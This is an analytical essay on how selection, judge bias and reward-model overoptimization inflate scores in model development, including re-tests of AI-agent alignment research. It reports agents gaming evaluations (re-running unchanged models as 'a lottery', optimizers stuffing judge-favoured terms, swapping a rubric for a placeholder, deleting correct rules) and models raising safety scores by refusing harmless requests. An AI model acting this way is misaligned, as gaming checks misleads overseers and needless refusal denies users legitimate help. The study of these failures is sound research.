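One remedy is to require more evidence before replacing the incumbent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and compares the candidate with the incumbent item by item, skipping items that both get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the team checks the stake, so the team can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

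ZayxShawn tried the rule on small Qwen2.5 models. In each round, a separate language model proposed one change to the models' instructions, and the loop scored the change on the same 40 problems. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Loops that kept any change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these failed to raise accuracy on 120 fresh problems. PACE accepted less than one change per run. But the useless changes often did little damage. The 3-billion-parameter model ended where it began, although all its accepted changes were useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points.

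In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement for the loop to find. PACE accepted that change and nothing else, whereas 30% to 42% of the changes the simple rule accepted were useless. Both rules led to the same final accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless candidates could accept about five. As Hu and Tang point out, the guarantee also assumes fresh items and a candidate fixed in advance, so it no longer holds when a loop reuses items or tests only the best of several candidates.

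Hu and Tang's preregistered study compared three other strict rules with simply keeping the higher scorer, and none produced better instructions overall. One rule picked a winner on half of the items and required it to win on the other half too. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points behind the simple rule on average. A rule that used earlier experiments to estimate how much to trust each gain ended 2.1 points behind. Both differences could be due to chance. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on TREC, scoring 7.4 points below the simple rule with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to accept even a good change. In exploratory runs on TREC with the smaller model, a variant of the betting test accepted no changes with 16 items, while the simple rule gained 15.8 points.

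These findings are compatible with ZayxShawn's because the experiments differed in the improvements available to find. A strict rule does well when there is one large improvement or none. TREC had a series of moderate improvements, and strict rules missed many of them.

Hu and Tang propose a further reason, which they call *lock-in*. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 70% scored 80% on the selection set, partly by luck. A candidate with a true accuracy of 75% and average luck will score 75%, so the loop will reject it. The incumbent's inflated score thus makes it harder for later candidates to be accepted, unless they are so similar to it that their scores are inflated too. This already excludes many harmful changes and some good ones, so adding a strict rule may mostly exclude more good ones.

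Some of Hu and Tang's data fit this account. With 16 items, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gain by 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for fresh items. In a small experiment on TREC, they drew a new selection set of 64 items every round, which prevents lock-in. With a new set each round, the loop accepted twice as many changes, and its held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This experiment is weak evidence because it had only three seeds per condition and the fresh-set runs had fewer usable candidates per round. Hu and Tang treat lock-in as a possible mechanism that they have not isolated.

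### When later variants depend on earlier scores

The formula for the winner's curse assumes that the candidates do not depend on the selection set. Under that assumption, even the top score among 1,000 equally good variants would be only about 3.2 standard errors too high. If a team builds new variants from those that scored well, small chance errors in their favor can add up to a much larger overstatement.

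*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show how reusing a held-out set for selection can overstate accuracy. The 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations, and had them vote on the label. The resulting classifier was more than 63% accurate on the held-out set.

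Chance correlations in a set of that size are typically about 0.01. The analyst kept only attributes above that level, so their correlations on the held-out set averaged about 0.015. One such attribute hardly improves the accuracy, but 500 together raise it by 13 points. A team does something similar when it combines many small changes that it kept because each one raised the score on the same 200 prompts.

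Dwork and colleagues' remedy, *Thresholdout*, restricts what the analyst learns from the held-out set. If a model scores about the same on the training and held-out sets, the analyst sees only the training score. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. Because most queries reveal almost nothing about the held-out items, the set can remain valid for a very large number of queries. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

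Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the same principle to competitions where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They describe an attack in which an entrant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined answers would score about 61% on the leaderboard but 50% on any other data. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt's algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

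Ordinary use of a leaderboard causes much less overfitting than an attack does. Blum and Hardt examined a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions and found little overfitting. Replacing the leaderboard with their algorithm barely changed the ranking. They suggest that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the algorithm.

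A development team learns more from the selection set if it reads individual failures and writes fixes for them. Hu and Tang's main study prevented this by showing the models mistakes from a separate pool of items, so inflation in an ordinary loop could be higher than they report. In their exploratory runs, where the mistakes came from the selection set, inflation with 16 items was 16.5 points instead of 13.6, but that difference is within the noise.

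### Inflated scores in the right order

The best-known evidence that heavy reuse can be harmless comes from image recognition. Researchers had been developing classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure. Every model they tested did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet their order hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

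new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their developers had tuned them more to the old images. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were harder. Annotators had checked every candidate image, and changing the share of annotators who had to approve an image shifted the models' average accuracy by up to 14 points. The study can't rule out that reuse inflated all the old scores equally, but it found no sign that reuse misled researchers about which models were better.

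Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can change while the ranking stays the same. Each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. Harder images then lower every score without moving a weaker classifier past a stronger one. For example, a change in difficulty that lowers one classifier from 83% to 73% would lower another from 78% to about 66%. The gap between them grows slightly, as it did on the new test set.

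Selection can also inflate scores without changing their order. If every laboratory publishes the best of 40 attempts on the same test set, all the published scores are too high by a similar amount, and the excess cancels when you compare them.

ImageNet is a favorable case, though, because the original test set has 50,000 images and the models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is under 0.2 points on 50,000 images but 2.8 points on 200 prompts, which is more than the difference between many ablations. Even on ImageNet, the order was less stable among close competitors. The model that ranked first on the original images came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth came first.

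### Comparing a tuned variant with an untuned one

Inflation can reverse a ranking when one variant has gone through more selection than another. Suppose the flattery team compares the best of its 40 variants with the original model, which it scored once. If the variants and the original are all equally good, the best variant will outscore the original about 98% of the time, since each of the 41 scores has the same chance of being the highest.

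*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes a reporting method called SIREN for comparisons of this kind. After the search ends, the team freezes its shortlist and takes a pool of items the search never used. It splits the pool in half, uses one half to set each candidate's weight, and computes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. A resampling procedure then gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the choice and the score.

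They tested the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using eleven open models and two ways of searching for prompts. On average, the top candidate's score on the full pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Conclusions about whether tuning had helped matched the reference in only 109 of 176 comparisons when based on that score, but in 167 when based on SIREN.

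These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which only slightly favors higher-scoring candidates. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, two candidates ten points apart get weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the top candidate may be better than that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of rule. They also tested a method that gives a cleaner estimate by repeatedly picking a single winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top candidate's score on the full pool. Luck therefore probably added just under a point to that score, which is small compared with the inflation in Hu and Tang's loops but enough to make a slight loss look like a gain.

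## What happens when selection follows the proxy's systematic errors?

Scoring unlimited items would eliminate sampling noise and the winner's curse it causes, but variant-specific bias would remain. Held-out prompts wouldn't reveal this bias, because the same judge would score them. The top variant then ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of the judge's errors in scoring it.

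### How much of the gain is real

Let the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of *s* and their biases a standard deviation of *b*. Assume that both are normally distributed and that a variant's bias has nothing to do with its quality. The correlation between the proxy's scores and the true scores is then

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *b*²)

The best of *K* candidates again scores κ standard deviations above the mean on average, and κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. A variant that is one standard deviation above the mean on the proxy is on average only *r* standard deviations above it in true quality. Therefore

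reported gain = κ√(*s*² + *b*²)

true gain = *r* · *s* · κ

The real gain is *r*² times the reported gain. The algebra is the same as for the winner's curse, with bias in place of noise.

When *s* and *b* are both two points, *r* is 0.71 and half of each reported gain is real, no matter how many items the team scores. The top-scoring variant out of 40 appears to be 6.1 points above average but is actually 3.1 points above it. A perfect evaluator would have found a variant 4.3 points above average, so this proxy is still well worth using.

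### Why a proxy can get worse during a project

Early variants tend to differ a lot in quality. Once the team has found the large improvements, the remaining candidates differ less, so *s* shrinks. The bias may not shrink, because changing the data or the prompt can still affect the length or tone of the answers without making them better.

The table covers four rounds of ten candidates each. The bias spread stays at two points, and the average change in each round has no effect on quality or bias. Decision accuracy refers to a random pair of candidates.

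| Round | *s* | *r* | Decision accuracy | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 75% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 65% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 58% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 54% | 3.1 | 0.05 |

A team that validated its judge in round 1 would have found it useful. By round 3, the same judge is only slightly better than chance, yet the reported gains are almost as large as before.

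If each round builds on the last winner and the effects add up, the final variant appears to have gained 14.1 points but has really gained 3.1, and the other 11 are accumulated bias. Suppose the team then compares this variant with a recipe it has never tuned, which is five points better than the original model and which the judge scores correctly. The judge rates the tuned variant nine points higher, although it is really about two points worse.

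How far this applies to a real project depends on whether *b* stays large. If the late candidates are small adjustments to one recipe, their biases may converge as quickly as their quality does, and *r* would hold steady. Nobody seems to have measured both spreads throughout a real project, so the table shows only what could go wrong.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies reward hacking in legal reasoning models, watches for the decline during training by tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of recent answers. It treats a drift toward zero as a warning. A development team would instead need the correlation across variants, which would also fall when *s* shrinks, even if no variant had learned to exploit the judge.

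### When bias and quality pull in opposite directions

The outlook is worse if the judge tends to underrate the better variants. A sycophancy judge that mistakes kindness for flattery, for instance, will mark down the variants that treat upset users best. If bias and quality have a correlation of ρ, then

*r* = (*s* + ρ*b*) / √(*s*² + *b*² + 2ρ*sb*)

At ρ = −0.5, *r* is still 0.5 when *s* and *b* are both two points. When *s* drops to half a point, *r* falls to −0.28, and choosing the top scorer makes the system worse on average. *r* turns negative once *s* is smaller than −ρ*b*, so a negative ρ that did little harm early on can lead the team to choose worse systems later. A positive ρ helps the team because the judge then exaggerates real differences.

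The normal distribution is also an assumption, and an optimistic one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers the case where the proxy's errors have a heavier tail than true quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal can then fall to zero, making further selection useless, or below zero, making it harmful.

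A proxy can have a tiny average error and still fail in this way. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that filter answers for safety and return the highest-rated one that passes. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate, the best of 100 is unsafe 63% of the time and the best of 500 is unsafe 99% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a team choosing among 40 independent variants would pick such a candidate a third of the time. *The random analyst* (2026) makes the related point that when a search uses one score to choose and another to report, even a very weak correlation between the first score and the second one's error can distort the result if the search is large enough.

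### Gold reward models and the turning point

Under the normal model with a positive *r*, true quality never falls as the team tests more candidates, but it rises more slowly than the proxy indicates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same split between quality and error, but measured declines in true quality that this split cannot explain.

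"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because human labels were too expensive for the measurements it needed. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The paper trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, keeping a tenth for validation. It then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The optimization methods were best-of-*n* selection among answers and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to increase its reward.

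They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. True reward peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-*n* formula, the whole gain is lost at twice the optimal distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

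They attribute part of α to the ordinary mixing of quality and error that *r* describes, and most of β to optimization producing answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The gold model can itself differ from what people want, and these measurements leave out that error.

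### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also described methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-*n* the expected true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. A team that sees true quality improve over its first few rounds therefore can't tell whether it will later fall.

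In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory limits the true gain to roughly the square root of the KL budget or of log *M*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of preference comparisons. As they increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log *M*), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. They compare the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution, which is also the model behind κ.

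Larger models don't eliminate the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models were trained to answer or refuse questions about images, using a proxy reward that checked only the form of the answer and favored refusals. In the smallest model, the reward rose while a much stronger judge's assessment fell. That judge classified 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking at 2 billion parameters and 18.3% at 32 billion, but it still rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. With a reward that also compared answers with a reference, that share fell to 26.4%. The first reward was deliberately poor, so a typical judge should do less harm.

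A more accurate judge can be worse for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges of creative writing trained to give only a verdict with judges trained to reason first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge at every judge size. But when the judges supplied preferences for training story-writing models, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak ratings from the reference judge in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate run, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate was also better for training than a later version of itself that was 82.3% accurate.

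This is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to choose which judge to optimize against. It is weaker evidence in favor of verdict-only judges, because the reference judge was also verdict-only and came from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare the resulting stories, the verdict-only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of its highest-rated stories opened with the same line.

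### Picking ablations and training on the score

Choosing the best of 40 ablations by hand is a form of best-of-*n* in which each draw is a whole trained model. The team can only pick from the models its recipes produced. In reinforcement learning, the score influences every update, so the model can move step by step to behavior that none of those recipes would have produced.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass, so a team that tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the team instead penalizes failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change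 to pass, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is an intuition about how training would go.

Real development falls between these cases. As MacDermott concedes, developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a passing one. A commenter adds that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which makes trying more of them less valuable. In a reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and argues that some proxies are better used in training and others held in reserve. A team that trains on its judge's preferences and then uses the same judge to pick variants has not reserved a separate proxy for evaluation.

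The 2022 curves don't show how many ablations are safe to run. They describe choosing among answers, so they don't apply to the divergence of only 2.7 that comes from choosing among 40 models. Two variants can differ enormously in how they answer. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods of optimization.

Gentle optimization is not always safe either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates the results for a toy model with five possible answers. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor answers that are rare at first. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* raises the true score from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. In the other, the proxy overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. Best-of-*n* lowers the true score from the start, and a much more restricted method, which represents prompt editing,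 lowers it to 0.04.

### Style

A judge's error can steer selection only if the variants differ in the feature that triggers it, and variants usually differ in style.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on five criteria. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The correlation with style could partly be a halo effect, in which a judge that likes an answer also praises its style.

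They then altered one model's answers. Inserting a factual error in each lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These changes are not equally large, since the error affected one fact and the sarcasm the whole answer. Still, selecting on such a score would reward a pleasant tone far more than factual accuracy.

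Wahi (2026) gives a more recent example in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on automated loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance and code assessment. One judge, which checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers, favored certain standard terms. The optimizer added a preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

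### Leniency

The judge in Wahi's field report was selectively lenient, which can distort a ranking in a way that uniform leniency would not. It scored a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the service had a memory leak that would eventually crash it. A human expert scored it 1. Another program hid every error it encountered, and the judge described this as defensive programming. Such a judge would favor a variant that learns to write tidy code with hidden faults over one that writes plainer, sounder code.

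The report sorts eleven observed failures into four classes: judge bias, faults in the scoring software or metric, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking. Some gave one candidate a large undeserved advantage, a kind of error the normal model leaves out. In one loop, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. This made the judge's output unreadable, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's ratings were, and the loop selected the placeholder. In another loop, a data error marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses, so the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt.

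Wahi concludes that an optimization loop follows the evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. The cases support this, though they come from one practitioner's systems and don't show how often it happens.

Improving the judge's instructions may not remove the bias. Wahi tried four successive revisions of a code-quality judge, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% (25 of 54 repositories) to 42.6% (23). Asking for the explanation before the score then raised it to 51.9% (28). These differences are small, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the repositories.

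### Self-preference

LLM judges often seem to prefer their own answers, but much of this may be ordinary uncertainty, since a judge that couldn't solve a problem is likely to misjudge other answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from uncertainty by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favored both answers equally, it had no special preference for its own.

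In a reproduction of four earlier studies, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant after correcting for it. The size of the correction varied widely between models. On a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference fell from 39.1% to 6.8%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 43.5% to 22.9%.

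These results concern a judge's own answers and don't show whether it favors other models in its family. A judge can also strongly favor another company's models, as GPT-6 Luna favored Claude systems in Han and Kim's study. If a team's variants all come from one base model, much of any such preference should cancel out when the judge compares them. It could still affect the comparison if some variants learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote, because those variants may then write more like the judge than the others do.

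## What did alignment projects find when they re-tested their development winners?

A development winner can do worse than expected in a later test for different reasons. If it scores lower than before but still beats its rivals, its first score was an *inflated level*. If a rival turns out to be better, the team relied on a *wrong ranking*. If the winner's advantage appears only on the tasks or models used during development, it has *failed to generalize*.

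A team can discover a wrong ranking only by re-testing some of the variants it rejected, and alignment projects seldom do that. They usually compare the winner with the model they started from, which shows whether development improved the model but not whether a rejected variant would have been better.

### A search through 1,601 training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the revised version of a study of AI agents as alignment researchers, gives the fullest account of such re-tests. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents proposed a total of 1,601 methods for training small open models.

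Three to five benchmarks made up the score for each failure. On each benchmark, the scoring program computed the share of *headroom* that a method closed:

headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 40%, while its ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks gets zero, regardless of the others.

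Scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents then determined which of the leading methods went on to the final Petri audit. The audit used conversations of one, three and five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and rated the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

### Winners against untrained models

For each of the ten failures, the method that topped the leaderboard on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This was a clean test because the hidden benchmark had not yet influenced any choice. If the methods had no effect, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,024 tries. The methods chosen for auditing also scored better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison, and they still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

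These winners generalized, although the hidden benchmarks were fairly close to the visible ones. Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as its visible counterpart in a new setting. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a fix for one did not have to work on the other. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing.

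The size of an improvement carried over less reliably than its direction. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed 82% of the headroom for deception and 79% for prompt injection on the visible benchmarks. In three-turn audits, the deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way. The audit scores are a judge's ratings rather than rates of misbehavior, so these percentages are only roughly comparable with the benchmark figures. Even so, reading the 82% as a general measure of honesty would greatly overestimate the improvement.

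The winner's curse probably inflated the benchmark scores too. Anthropic reports that repeated runs on deception closed 85% of the headroom on average, so the search reliably reaches such scores. But repeating the search doesn't remove the inflation, because the score for each run is the highest one found.

Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent re-ran an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues did not report any flagged method as a winner.

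The safety score also did not measure losses in other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten probably reflect a real decline. If a team cares about instruction-following, a ranking that ignores drops of this size could easily put the wrong method first.

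### Audits along the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the ranking itself when they audited some of the methods that had lost. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked every method that had a positive score and had passed the capability check. They then picked one near the bottom, one at the 10th percentile, one near the middle and the winner, and ran 100 three-turn audits on each. Lower scores are safer:

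| Failure | Untrained model | Bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Middling methods scored about as well as the best ones on the benchmarks, while poor methods scored worse. For prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, it scored slightly better than the winner.

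If we count the untrained model as a fifth system, each failure gives ten pairs, and the benchmarks and the audit rank 18 of the 20 pairs the same way. This decision accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose methods from all along the leaderboard, which made most of the pairs easy to rank.

The benchmarks and the audit rank two pairs differently, and only one of these differences is clearly a ranking error. The bottom deception method had a positive benchmark score, but in the audit it did significantly worse than no training. A team that kept every change with a positive benchmark score would have kept this method and made its model more deceptive.

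The other disagreement, between the middle deception method and the winner, may be chance. Their audit scores were 5.42 ± 0.64 and 5.65 ± 0.61, a difference of about 0.2 ± 0.9 points when the margins are combined. The winner could therefore be up to 0.7 points better than the middle method or up to 1.1 points worse. It would take many more than 100 audits per method to tell whether a difference that small is real.

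Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening and say that four methods on each of two failures cannot decide between them:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method does reasonably well on them, further gains may have nothing to do with what the audit measures. In that case, the order at the top of the leaderboard is uninformative.
- The models may have a floor. Small models trained for 30 minutes may be unable to become much safer, so the top methods really are about equally good and the team loses little by choosing any of them.
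- Audit scores may improve with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Going from 5% to 10% of headroom closed would then help as much as going from 40% to 80%. The curve would look flat near the top even though the benchmarks still ranked the methods correctly.

Another of their experiments bears on the second explanation. They repeated the search for two failures, but let agents train a method only if a judge found it surprising enough. For power seeking, the best methods with and without this rule both closed 41% of the headroom on the benchmarks, but the surprising one was rated far safer in the audit at every conversation length. The best method without the rule was therefore not close to the safest behavior this model could reach with the same training budget.

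For sycophancy, the benchmarks and the audit ranked the two methods in opposite order. The surprising method closed 34% of the headroom on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the ordinary one, but it did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. This is the clearest wrong ranking among strong methods in the study, though it comes from only one search with the rule and one without.

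The rule may have made such a mistake more likely. In the ordinary searches, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Many of the benchmarks' errors probably affect these similar methods in the same way, but an unusual method may trigger different errors. If so, a leaderboard is least trustworthy when a new kind of method jumps to the top.

### Selection on a single benchmark

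Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. They had one team work on prompt injection with only Open Prompt Injection as its score, then tested the winning method on three benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The results were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (used for selection) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
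| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The paper concludes from the two Tensor Trust results that the method learned superficial features of one benchmark and did not fix the underlying failure. That conclusion is too strong. The method failed to generalize to the Tensor Trust family of attacks, but the improvement carried over almost completely to InjecAgent, which tests agents that use tools, quite a different setting. The paper shows the InjecAgent result in a chart but doesn't discuss it.

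A team would therefore have judged this winner a success if it re-tested only on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, but a failure if it used only Tensor Trust. The main study's scoring rule would have given the method zero because it made the model worse on extraction attacks.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. They proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 reached the scoring stage. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues also tested each team's winner on three measures that the team had not optimized for. For each winner, one measure rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale.

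That average needs some care because one of the three measures was the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. A method that only made the model refuse more would lower this measure and raise the two jailbreak measures, and the changes could cancel. But two of the three measures fell for every team, so each winner must have done worse on at least one jailbreak measure. This is a severe failure to generalize, given how much the winners had gained on their own benchmarks.

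Using several benchmarks seems to have prevented this in the main study, where the winning jailbreak method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The evidence for that explanation covers only two kinds of failure, with one team per benchmark. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce methods that generalize, and recommend optimizing for as many as possible by default.

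### Raising the score by refusing

A model can often improve a safety score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In the jailbreak experiment, a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless prompts. The rejected methods closed an average of 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless prompts, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without the check, models that refused almost everything would have topped the leaderboard.

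Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior at once. Running dozens of benchmarks on every submission would have taken too long, so the agents optimized the score from a Petri audit of 548 conversations. The main study had used a Petri audit as its expensive final evaluator. In this search the audit score guided development, and the agents soon found its weakness.

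The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, where 100 would mean perfect behavior in all ten areas. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.61, and every submission that scored higher failed the refusal check. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 refused too much, and for 63 that was the only problem.

Apart from refusals, the 48.02 submission looked much better than the accepted winner. It closed more headroom in nine of the ten areas, including 57.8% against 13.3% for self-harm and 64.5% against 16.7% for sycophancy or delusion. The judge rated its excessive refusal at 1.87 on average, on a scale where the untrained model scored 1.01 and an outright refusal of a harmless request scores 10. That average could mean that about one conversation in ten got a 10, or that about one in five got a 5 for excessive caution, with the rest getting a 1.

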